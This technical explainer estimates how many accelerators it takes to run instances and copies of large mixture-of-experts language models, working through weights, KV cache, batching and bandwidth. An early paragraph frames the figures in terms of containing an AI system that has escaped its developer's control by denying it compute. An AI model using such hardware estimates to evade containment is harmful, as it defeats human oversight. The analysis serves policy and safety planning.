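# How much hardware it takes to run copies of a frontier AI model

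## What happens when a trained model runs

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting one piece at a time. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code or carry out research tasks with little supervision. A developer trains the model once, which is slow and expensive. Anyone with the trained model and enough suitable chips can then run it to produce output, which is called inference. The chips are usually accelerators, which are built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs.

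The amount of hardware inference takes matters economically because it determines how much work a given stock of chips can do. It also matters for safety. Some proposals for dealing with an AI system that has escaped its developer's control rely on denying it computing power, and whether that could work depends on how much the system needs. If eight chips are enough to run a capable model, governments would have to watch far more buildings than if it needed thousands of chips in one building, and any legal cap on unmonitored chip holdings would have to be very low.

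### Tokens, weights and the forward pass

Before a model can work on a text, software splits the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A 75,000-word novel is roughly 100,000 tokens. The software then replaces each token with a list of numbers, and everything the model does after that is arithmetic on those lists.

The arithmetic combines the lists with the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights are ordinary files. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own servers without the developer's cloud service, as news.at explains in *Mistral Large 4*, its report on a model whose weights the French developer Mistral AI published on 29 October 2026.

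A forward pass is one run of the calculation, from the text so far to a prediction of the next token. It goes through a stack of layers, of which Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 80. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block then transforms the result. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, counts four matrix multiplications in sequence in a traditional layer. The first computes the query, key and value vectors that attention uses, the second projects the result of attention back into the main stream of numbers, and the last two make up the feedforward block. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and starts another forward pass for the next one. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000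 passes.

Attention needs the key and value vectors of every earlier token on every pass. Recomputing them each time would be very wasteful, so the chips keep them in memory. This store, called the KV cache, grows with each token of the conversation or task. The cache is also why inference has two phases with different demands. During prefill, the chips can process the whole input in one pass because all of its tokens are already available. During decode, they generate the output one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before.

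Training also uses the forward pass, but adds further steps. The training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, so training needs far more hardware than running the model. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, frontier training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs, while a single running instance uses a few dozen. Mistral Large 4, the model in the news.at report, shows the same gap at a smaller scale. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that the company trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. According to news.at, every usage example in the documentation that accompanies the weights runs on eight GPUs. If the chips were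 of the same type, the training cluster could host about 475 instances of the model.

### What a chip supplies

Inference uses a chip's memory capacity, memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed. Capacity is how much data the chip can hold, bandwidth is how many bytes it can read from memory per second, and arithmetic speed is how many floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it can do per second, written FLOP/s. A shortage of any one of these can limit inference and leave the other two partly unused.

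The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022. Nvidia's specifications for the main version list 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second (TB/s), so the chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory once. If each weight is stored in 8 bits (one byte), a single H100 can hold at most 80 billion weights, with no room left for a KV cache. In some of its text, Nvidia rounds the bandwidth down to 3 TB/s, the preliminary figure from the chip's launch.

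The same specifications list the chip's arithmetic speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that rate assumes sparsity, a hardware feature that doubles the speed of networks in which a regular pattern of weights is zero. NVIDIA's technical description of the chip gives 2,000 trillion without sparsity and 4,000 trillion with it (NVIDIA, 2022). A model that has not been pruned to have this pattern runs at the lower rate, so the realistic peak for ordinary inference is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits. In practice, inference often achieves only a small fraction of that peak, and this fraction is called the utilisation.

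A large model does not fit on one chip, and the chips that share it have to exchange intermediate results in every layer. The H100 has a dedicated link for this, NVLink, which carries 900 GB/s, roughly a quarter of the speed at which the chip can read its own memory. Connections between servers are slower still.

Analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak FLOP/s. The A100, Nvidia's previous data-centre GPU, reaches 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H100 about 1,000 trillion, so 1,000 A100s amount to roughly 310 H100e. Both rates must be for the same number format. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, and comparing its 16-bit rate with the H100's 8-bit rate would halve the result to about 0.16 H100e per chip.

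The H100e also measures only arithmetic performance. According to NVIDIA, the H100 has nearly twice the memory bandwidth of the preceding generation, so an A100 has a little over half an H100's bandwidth but counts as less than a third of an H100e. Where bandwidth is the bottleneck, older chips can do more inference than H100s with the same H100e total.

### Instances and copies

An instance is a set of chips that together hold one full set of a model's weights. A copy is one continuous stream of work by the model, such as a single conversation or an agent working on a task. People often use the two words interchangeably, which can make an estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, because one instance can serve many copies at once.

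The reason is the mismatch between memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed. Erdil's simplest case is a model that fits on one chip, uses all its weights for every token and processes only a short text. For each token, the chip must read every weight from memory once and perform about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. The chip can do the reading and the arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the time per token.

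An H100 running a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights takes about 2.4 milliseconds to read the weights (8 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s). The arithmetic comes to 16 billion operations, which the chip could finish in about 8 microseconds. When serving one copy, the chip would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for memory.

The solution is to let many requests share each reading of the weights. Once the chip has read a block of weights, it can apply them to the next token of each conversation in turn, with almost no extra reading time. The number of requests that an instance computes together is called the batch size. In this example, the batch size could rise to about 300 before the arithmetic took as long as the reading, and until then no copy would run any slower. At that batch size, one chip would run one instance, which would amount to about 300 copies.

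Real batches are usually smaller because of the KV cache, which this simple case leaves out. The copies share the weights, but each has its own cache, which takes up memory and which the chip has to read separately.

Epoch AI's "few dozen" GPUs and the eight in Mistral's examples are both figures for an instance, not for one copy. They can differ because newer GPUs hold more memory than older ones, and because operators may shorten the reading time by spreading a model over more chips than it needs.

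### The example model

The calculations that follow all use the same example model so that their results can be compared. The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token. Its weights take 8 bits each, and its KV cache takes 100 kilobytes (KB) per token of context.

Total and active parameters differ in models that use a design called mixture of experts. In a conventional, "dense" model, every weight helps compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component that selects a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts, and each step uses four of them plus one expert that all tokens share. Five experts would be about 4 percent of the expert weights, but the active share of the whole model is closer to 5 percent, presumably because parts such as attention work on every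 token.

Developers like the mixture-of-experts design because it lets them enlarge a model without a matching increase in the arithmetic per token. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts, so all the weights have to stay where the chips can reach them quickly. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit hardware with a lot of memory relative to its computing power.

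The example's parameter counts closely follow those of Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 52 billion active, according to Mistral AI's product page, *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Exame reported at the time of the October preview that its documentation listed 49 billion active parameters, but the difference is too small to affect any estimate here. Other recent models whose developers publish their sizes are similarly large. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares seven of them, along with their scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

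| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 36 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | about 5% | 38 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 4.2% | 46 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% | 45 |
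| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% | 39 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 5.6% | 42 |

The median model in this group has 1.0 trillion parameters, and the median number of active parameters is 42 billion, so the example is typical in total size but requires slightly more arithmetic than usual.

Eight-bit weights are a reasonable middle setting. The 8-bit format halves storage and doubles arithmetic throughput compared with 16 bits, and NVIDIA designed the H100 to switch between the two formats layer by layer to preserve the model's accuracy. Operators can compress further, at some risk to quality.

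The cache figure is the least certain of the four numbers because it is a plausible assumption rather than a developer's specification. A model with 60 layers that stored 800 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits each, would need 96 KB per token. Designs that store more or fewer numbers per layer can need several times more or less. At 100 KB per token, a copy with 100,000 tokens of context needs 10 GB for its cache. A copy that filled the million-token context that Mistral Large 4 allows would need 100 GB, which is more than an H100 can hold.

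The largest uncertainty is the size of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies do not publish parameter counts for these models, and outside estimates rest on indirect evidence. The example can still be rescaled, because the memory for weights grows in proportion to total parameters and the arithmetic per token in proportion to active parameters. A closed model with five times as many total and active parameters would need five times as much memory for weights and five times as much arithmetic per token.

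Size is also a loose guide to ability. In the comparison by Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3 has almost nine times the parameters of GLM-5.3-Flash and scores two points higher, while Mistral Large 4 is more than three times the size of GLM-5.3-Flash and scores four points lower. Developers can trade more computation in training for less in running. Epoch AI lists distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one, as one way to do this. In Epoch AI's account, such trades usually span a few orders of magnitude at most. Within that range, the hardware needed for a given level of ability can fall after a model first reaches that level.

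## Memory: how many chips it takes to hold a model

Because an instance has to hold all of a model's weights, it has a minimum size, which depends on two properties of the model and one of the chip:

weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

minimum number of chips = weight memory ÷ memory per chip, rounded up

The example model's 8-bit weights take up 1 terabyte (TB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the smallest possible instance has 13 H100s (1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12.5). That leaves only 40 GB for everything else, enough cache for about 400,000 tokens, or four copies with 100,000 tokens of context each.

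In practice an operator would use 16. Manufacturers mount H100s in servers of eight, and the software that spreads a model over several chips works best when it can cut each layer into equal parts. Developers design models with this in mind. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" project, says its developers chose 256 experts partly because 256 is a power of two and a multiple of 128, so the experts divide easily among chips. Sixteen chips would get 16 experts each, while 13 chips could not share them equally. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total, so 280 GB remains after the weights.

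### Fewer bits per weight

The simplest way to lower the minimum number of chips is to store each weight in fewer bits. Developers long kept weights as 16-bit numbers, at which the example model would need 2 TB, or 25 H100s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek moved to 8 bits for a model with 671 billion parameters. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of memory system, puts the 16-bit version of the same model at over 1.34 TB. The model would therefore need 17 H100s at 16 bits and nine at 8 bits.

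At 4 bits per number, the example's weights take 0.5 TB. That needs seven H100s, so a single eight-chip server can hold the weights with 140 GB to spare. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so 4-bit formats usually group the numbers into small blocks and store a scale factor for each block. In the format DeepSeek uses for its newest cache, every 16 numbers share one 8-bit scale factor, so the average is 4.5 bits per number.

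"4-bit" models are therefore somewhat larger than the formula suggests. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take 1.4 TB at exactly 4 bits. The cloud provider Hyperstack lists the published files at 1.56 TB, about 11 percent more, presumably because of the scale factors and because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. The model takes up still more memory in use. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, gives 102.75 GB of weights on each of 16 chips, or 1.64 TB in total. With the same overheads, the example model's 4-bit weights would take 0.56 to 0.59 TB. One server of eight H100s would still hold them, but with 50 to 80 GB left for the cache instead of 140 GB.

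Newer chips have more memory, which lowers the minimum further. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more memory, the B200 is its successor, and the MI355X is a competing chip from AMD. The counts below use the formula without overheads.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for the example at 8 bits (1 TB) | Chips for the example at 4 bits (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 7 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 4 |
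| B200 | 192 GB | 6 | 3 |
| MI355X | 288 GB | 4 | 2 |

### What lower precision costs in quality

Rounding a weight changes it slightly, and large enough errors make the model worse. Developers can limit the damage with quantisation-aware training, which rounds the weights during the forward pass so the model learns to work with rounded numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used this method to bring the expert weights of its V4 models down to 4 bits. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot AI did the same for Kimi K3, starting at the supervised fine-tuning stage, when a developer first trains the raw model on examples of good answers.

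Developers now publish some of the largest open-weight models in 4-bit format, and Kimi K3 ranks near the top of the seven open models compared earlier. This suggests that quality loss is small when the developer trains for 4 bits, but the evidence is indirect because it does not compare the same model at 4 and 8 bits.

Direct measurements are better for the cache than for the weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports "only marginal performance degradation" from a 4-bit cache, again with quantisation-aware training. The developers kept the part of the cache that covers the most recent tokens at 8 bits because it was sensitive to rounding. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) compares published methods for shrinking the cache and finds that simple rounding schemes lose quality faster and faster below 4 bits. More careful schemes work at lower precision. For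 example, KVQuant reaches 3 bits with a rise of less than 0.1 in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and 2 bits with a modest loss that varies by task.

An operator who has only 16-bit or 8-bit weights can also round them after training, but will probably lose more accuracy than a developer who trained for the lower precision. For the example model, 8 bits is a safe assumption, and 4 bits is realistic if the developer trained it for that. Going from 8 bits to 4 mostly saves memory, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek-AI points out.

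### How large the KV cache gets

Most of the memory that the weights leave free goes to the KV cache. Singh gives the size of one copy's cache as:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value, since the chips store both. Heads are attention units that run in parallel within a layer, each drawing different information from the earlier text. In the original design, full attention, each head has its own keys and values. The number of heads times the numbers per head then usually equals the model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes through the layers.

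Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that is small by current standards, uses full attention and has 40 layers, each with 40 heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, its cache takes 2 × 40 × 40 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 0.82 megabytes (MB), per token. The cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens would fill an H100.

Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 64 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so its cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. If each head had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large. Singh calculates that the cache for one copy with 128,000 tokens of context takes 42 GB.

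DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention goes further by storing, for each token, one short list of numbers per layer (the "latent"), from which the model can recover what all the heads need. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a latent of 576 numbers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, it stores 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, which matches the 70.272 KB that Zhao and colleagues publish. The example model's 100 KB is about 40 percent higher, so it is a reasonable and slightly cautious figure for a model of this design.

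Estimates of how much latent attention saves differ because they use different baselines. *FengHuang* reports a reduction of up to tenfold compared with full attention. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in a class with 57-fold compression. The larger figure follows from DeepSeek-V3's dimensions. With full attention, each of its 128 heads would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while the latent takes 576.

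More recent designs need a far smaller cache than the example. The V4 models merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, and DeepSeek-AI reports that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs a tenth as much cache as the earlier V3.2. In V4.1-Flash, layers also reuse each other's entries, which are stored at 4 bits. This reduces the part of the cache that grows with context to 890 bytes per token.

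| Model | How it stores keys and values | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Full attention | 819 KB | 82 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query attention | 516 KB | 52 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | Grouped-query attention | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| Example model | Assumed | 100 KB | 10 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Merged, shared between layers, 4-bit | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB, plus a fixed amount for recent tokens |

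In Kimi K3, by contrast, 69 of the 93 layers keep a state of constant size however long the text gets, and only the other 24 keep a growing cache, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Even so, AMD estimates that a context of a million tokens takes 14.4 GiB (15.5 GB) on each of eight MI355X chips, or about 118 KB per token in total, though some of that may be data that several chips store in duplicate. The 100 KB assumption is therefore close to AMD's estimate for one of the largest 2026 models, and about a hundred times what DeepSeek's most compressed model needs.

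### What an operator can change

The attention design is part of the trained model, so an operator who has only the weights cannot simply switch to a more compact one. The operator can save memory in other ways without the developer's help. The least risky is to allocate cache memory more efficiently. Early serving software reserved enough memory for each request to hold the longest possible text, and Singh cites measurements in which this wasted 60 to 80 percent of the cache memory. Current software allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows and wastes less than 4 percent.

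Copies that start from the same text can also share that part of the cache without changing the output. Suppose 16 H100s run the example model at 8 bits, with 280 GB free, and each copy has 100,000 tokens of context. If every context is different, each copy needs 10 GB and 28 copies fit. If all the copies start with the same 50,000 tokens of instructions and documents, the chips store that 5 GB of cache once, each copy adds 5 GB of its own, and 55 copies fit.

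Deleting cache entries that seem unimportant saves more memory but is riskier. Some of the methods Singh reviews keep only about a quarter of the entries and come close to full accuracy on broad tests of long texts, but they can fail abruptly when the answer depends on a deleted detail. An operator can also move part of the cache to slower memory outside the accelerators, which saves space but takes more time.

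### From the minimum to a working instance

Moonshot AI's deployment guides for Kimi K2 call for twice as many chips as the weights alone need. Kimi K2 is close in size to the example model, with 1.04 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active, according to AgentWiki's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2*. For the 8-bit weights and a context of 256,000 tokens, the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 H200s as the smallest unit, though eight would hold the weights. For the 4-bit weights of a later version, the *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives eight H200s, though four would hold the weights.

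Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, so the 8-bit weights of Kimi K2 would leave 88 GB, or 11 GB per chip. The cache has to share that space with other data and overhead. AMD lists several items that its estimate for Kimi K3 leaves out, including working space for attention, buffers for communication between chips, memory lost to fragmentation, and rearranged duplicates of the weights. An operator who accepted shorter contexts and fewer simultaneous requests might manage with less hardware than Moonshot AI recommends, but the recommended size is a better guide to what works reliably.

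The number of chips used for Kimi K3 is also rounded up. Its 1.56 TB of files would fit on 12 H200s, but the user's report describes a deployment on 16. Six of AMD's chips would hold the files, but AMD's plan uses eight, and the weights and one full million-token context take up 71 percent of their memory. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, likewise publishes configurations for Kimi K3 with eight and 16 chips.

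The example model therefore needs 16 H100s at 8 bits, or one server of eight at 4 bits. The 16 H100s have room for 28 copies with 100,000 tokens of context each. The eight have room for 14 by the plain formula, or five to eight after the overheads seen with Kimi K3. These limits come from memory alone, and bandwidth or arithmetic may set lower ones. An instance would need 100 copies with 100,000 tokens each before its caches used as much memory as the 8-bit weights.

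### Sizes of current models, published and estimated

The same division gives the minimum number of chips for any model whose size is known. The sizes of the open-weight models in the table come from the developers' reports and the Tom's Hardware comparison. The rows below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are estimates or assumptions about closed models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | H100s at 8 bits | H100s at 4 bits | Basis |
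|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 | 18 | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 20 | 10 | Published |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 14 | 7 | Published |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 13 | 7 | Published |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 10 | 5 | Published |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 9 | 5 | Published |
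| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 7 | 4 | Published |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 1–10 trillion | 50–300 billion | 13–125 | 7–63 | Active: Epoch AI's estimate; total: derived from it |
| OpenAI "Orion" | 2 trillion dense-equivalent | – | 25 | 13 | Dean's guess |
| Leading model of early 2027 in AI 2027 | 10 trillion dense-equivalent | – | 125 | 63 | Dean's assumption |

Besides the 552 billion parameters listed in the table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 196 billion in lookup tables, which DeepSeek's system keeps in the servers' ordinary memory. If an operator put the lookup tables on the accelerators, the minimum at 8-bit precision would rise from seven H100s to ten.

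For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 50 to 300 billion active parameters but does not estimate the total, which determines the memory needed. In the open mixture-of-experts models compared earlier, 2.9 to 5.6 percent of the parameters are active. If the same holds for GPT-5, its total is roughly 1 to 10 trillion. At the lower end it would be the size of the example model, and at the upper end it would require 16 servers of eight H100s at 8 bits per parameter. The range is wide because it combines two uncertain estimates, and OpenAI may use a quite different active share.

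The last two rows come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress. "Dense-equivalent" means the size of a conventional model that would cost as much to run, not the number of stored weights. Dean gets 10 trillion parameters for early 2027 by scaling up from GPT-4, assuming about a thousand times as much training computation, and calls the prediction naive. In the scenario, better algorithms then shrink the most capable model to 2 trillion by the end of 2027.

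### The cache in AI 2027's calculation

Dean uses the 10-trillion-parameter figure to work out how many copies a hypothetical 2027 inference chip could serve. The chip has as much silicon as 60 H100s and 17.8 TB of memory, as much as 222 H100s. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 5 TB. Dean sets aside another 1.8 TB for miscellaneous purposes, which leaves 11 TB for the KV cache. Assuming an average of 20,000 tokens per copy, a hidden dimension of 50,000 and 250 layers, Dean concludes that the chip could serve 440 copies, and that 1,000 such chips could serve 440,000.

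Dividing 11 TB among 440 copies gives each copy 25 GB, or 1.25 MB for each of its 20,000 tokens. Under full attention, the stated dimensions give a cache ten times that size, because each token needs 2 × 250 × 50,000 = 25 million numbers, which take 12.5 MB at 4 bits. One copy would then need 250 GB, so 11 TB would hold 44 copies, or 22 with an 8-bit cache.

Dean's total of 440 therefore requires a cache ten times smaller than full attention would produce at 4 bits, or 20 times smaller at 8 bits. The forecast gives no compression method, so the factor of ten may be an unstated assumption or an arithmetic error. Dean's other case, with ten copies spread over ten chips, implies roughly the same cache per copy, so the two cases are at least consistent with each other.

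Developers can shrink the cache by more than tenfold. Llama 3 70B shrinks it by a factor of eight by sharing keys and values between heads. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per layer, about a 25th of the 14,336 in a full cache based on its hidden dimension of 7,168. The same reduction would cut the cache of Dean's model to 0.5 MB per token and raise the number of copies from 440 to 1,100.

The assumed context length, by contrast, may make the estimate too high. Twenty thousand tokens is short for software agents that work on long tasks, and several of the models above accept a million. At 100,000 tokens per copy, there would be room for 88 copies with Dean's cache and 220 with the more compact one. The result of 440 is therefore plausible for short contexts and compressed attention, but it could easily be several times too high or too low. The scenario's speed estimates depend on the same cache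 figure, because the chips have to read the cache for every token they produce.

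## Arithmetic and bandwidth: what each token costs

An instance with enough memory to hold a model can still be slow and expensive to run. How fast it produces text depends on how fast its chips calculate and how fast they read their memory. Usually one of these limits the speed and the other is underused.

### Two operations per active parameter

The multiplication and addition for each active weight give a simple rule for the arithmetic:

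FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

The example model has 50 billion active parameters and needs two FLOP for each, so a token takes 100 billion (10^11) FLOP. At its 8-bit peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 could do the arithmetic for 20,000 tokens a second, or for a 1,000-token answer in a twentieth of a second. Epoch AI applies the same rule to its estimate of GPT-5's active parameters and gets 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

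The rule leaves out part of the work of attention. For each new token, the chips compare its query with the keys of the earlier tokens and combine their values, which takes longer as the text grows. Erdil gives this extra work as:

attention FLOP per token = 4 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens of context

For Llama 3 70B this comes to 2.6 million FLOP per token of context, so attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights (140 billion FLOP) once the context reaches about 53,000 tokens. Latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses to shrink its cache, needs more arithmetic because it raises the numbers per head in this formula from 128 to 512, as Erdil points out. With DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and 128 heads, attention takes more arithmetic than the weights before the context reaches 5,000 tokens, and about 20 times as much at 100,000.

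Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, left the arithmetic of attending to earlier tokens out of a 2026 blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel because he considers it generally small. Leaving it out is reasonable for short texts and for designs in which each new token attends to only some of the earlier ones. For a model like DeepSeek-V3 with a long context, two operations per active parameter is only a lower bound. According to *InferenceX Articles* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, the other leading open-weight developers have moved from latent attention to designs based on grouped queries, partly because the extra arithmetic is a heavy load for agents that read a lot of input.

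### Why prefill and decode hit different limits

Suppose 16 H100s hold the example model and a user submits a prompt of 100,000 tokens. The chips can read the full terabyte of weights in 19 milliseconds, and they need to read it only once for all the input tokens. The arithmetic comes to 10^16 FLOP, which takes the chips 0.31 seconds at their peak rate. That is about 17 times as long as reading the weights, so arithmetic limits prefill.

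The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read 50 GB of active weights and the 10 GB cache, which takes about 1.1 milliseconds if the data is spread evenly. The arithmetic takes only 3 microseconds, so bandwidth now limits the speed and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian research institute imec, generalises this to a "roofline", in which either data movement or computation limits speed, and says that data movement is almost always the limit during generation.

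An input token and an output token need the same arithmetic for the weights but occupy the chips for very different lengths of time. Commercial prices are consistent with this, since providers typically charge about a fifth as much for input tokens as for output tokens (Patil 2026, *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*). Some operators process input and generate output on separate groups of machines so that they can tune each group for its own bottleneck.

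Chips can skip the prefill for any text whose cache the operator has kept. This matters most for agents, which send nearly the same long history back to the model after every action. SemiAnalysis built a test from recorded coding-agent sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. In the median case, the chips could reuse up to 99.2 percent of the input, leaving about 1,100 new tokens to process.

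### The best batch size

Batching puts the idle arithmetic units to work. For the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short texts, Erdil gives this formula:

time per pass = the larger of p × N ÷ B and 2 × N × b ÷ C

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, N the number of parameters, B the memory bandwidth, C the chip's FLOP/s and b the batch size. The first expression is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with the batch size. Every pass produces one token per request, so the chip time per token is the time per pass divided by b.

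The two times are equal at the batch size

b* = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

The number of parameters cancels out, so b* depends only on the chip and the number format. For an H100 at 8 bits, b* is 1 × 2 × 10^15 ÷ (2 × 3.35 × 10^12), or about 300. It is the same at 16 bits, because each weight takes twice as many bytes and the chip calculates half as fast. If an operator stores the weights in 4 bits but the chip calculates in 8, b* falls to about 150.

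For the 8-billion-parameter model used earlier, the formulas give these ideal results on one H100:

| Batch size | Time per pass | Tokens/s for each copy | Tokens/s for the chip | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 ms | 419 | 419 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 2.4 ms | 419 | 12,600 | 10% |
| 300 | 2.4 ms | 417 | 125,000 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 24 ms | 42 | 125,000 | 100% |

Reducing the batch size below 300 makes each token more expensive without making any copy faster, while increasing it above 300 slows every copy without making tokens cheaper. Erdil concludes that an operator with more than b* requests should send the surplus to another instance.

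Real chips don't sustain their rated speeds. Erdil assumes that an H100 reaches at most 70 percent of its peak arithmetic and 75 percent of its peak bandwidth, which lowers b* only slightly, to about 280. Other chips have a similar b*. StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* lists 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits and 7.4 TB/s for Google's seventh-generation TPU, which gives about 310. Pope puts b* at around 300 for most GPUs and says it has stayed fairly stable across Nvidia generations.

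Requests don't have to arrive at the same moment to share a batch. Pope compares the server to a railway where a train leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one pass waits for the next, so its first token takes at most about 40 milliseconds. The operator still needs enough requests in progress at once to fill the batches.

### Mixture of experts needs a much larger batch

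A copy of the example model uses 5 percent of the weights for each token, but the next copy's token usually uses different experts. Erdil estimates how many weights a batch uses by assuming that each token's experts are chosen independently and evenly. If each token uses one in every s experts, a batch of b tokens uses a share of 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the experts.

If all the example model's weights were in experts, s would be 20. One token would then use 5 percent of the weights, ten tokens 40 percent, and 100 tokens more than 99 percent, so a small batch saves very little reading. With ten copies, the chips read 400 GB of weights per pass instead of 50 GB. That is still 40 GB per token, and each copy runs at about an eighth of the speed it would have alone. In practice, tokens probably share somewhat more of the weights, since all tokens use parts such as attention and copies working on similar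 text may choose similar experts.

Once the batch is large enough to use every expert, the reading time depends on total parameters and the arithmetic on active parameters. The best batch size rises by the ratio between them:

b* = p × C ÷ (2 × B) × total parameters ÷ active parameters

For the example model this is 300 × 20, or about 6,000 requests. The number of chips does not change this figure, because a larger instance reads and calculates faster in the same proportion.

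Pope derives the same formula in the lecture for Patel but gets about 2,400 for DeepSeek's model, because he uses a ratio of 8, based on 32 of 256 experts being active. But the parameter counts he gives for DeepSeek V3, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion, make the ratio 19 and b* about 5,700, close to the value in the example. He adds that operators usually choose a batch two or three times the calculated size because real systems are less efficient than the formula.

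### Long contexts and the size of the cluster

The calculation so far ignores the KV cache, which matters a great deal at these batch sizes. The sources do not include this calculation for a model like the example, so the numbers below are calculated from its assumed dimensions and the H100's specifications. They are upper limits because they assume full rated bandwidth, no communication time between chips, and memory completely filled with weights and caches.

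Six thousand copies with 100,000 tokens of context each need 60 TB for their caches. Together with the weights, the caches fill 763 H100s, while 16 are enough to host the model. Even with 763 chips, the arithmetic units would be mostly idle, because for each token a chip would need 3 milliseconds to read a 10 GB cache but only 50 microseconds for the arithmetic. Batching cannot reduce the cache reading, because each copy has its own cache. At 100 KB of cache per token of context, reading the cache takes longer than the arithmetic once the context exceeds about 1,700 tokens, and bandwidth then limits decoding at every batch size.

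| Context per copy | Copies | H100s needed | Tokens/s per H100 | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 28 | 16 | 73 | 0.4% |
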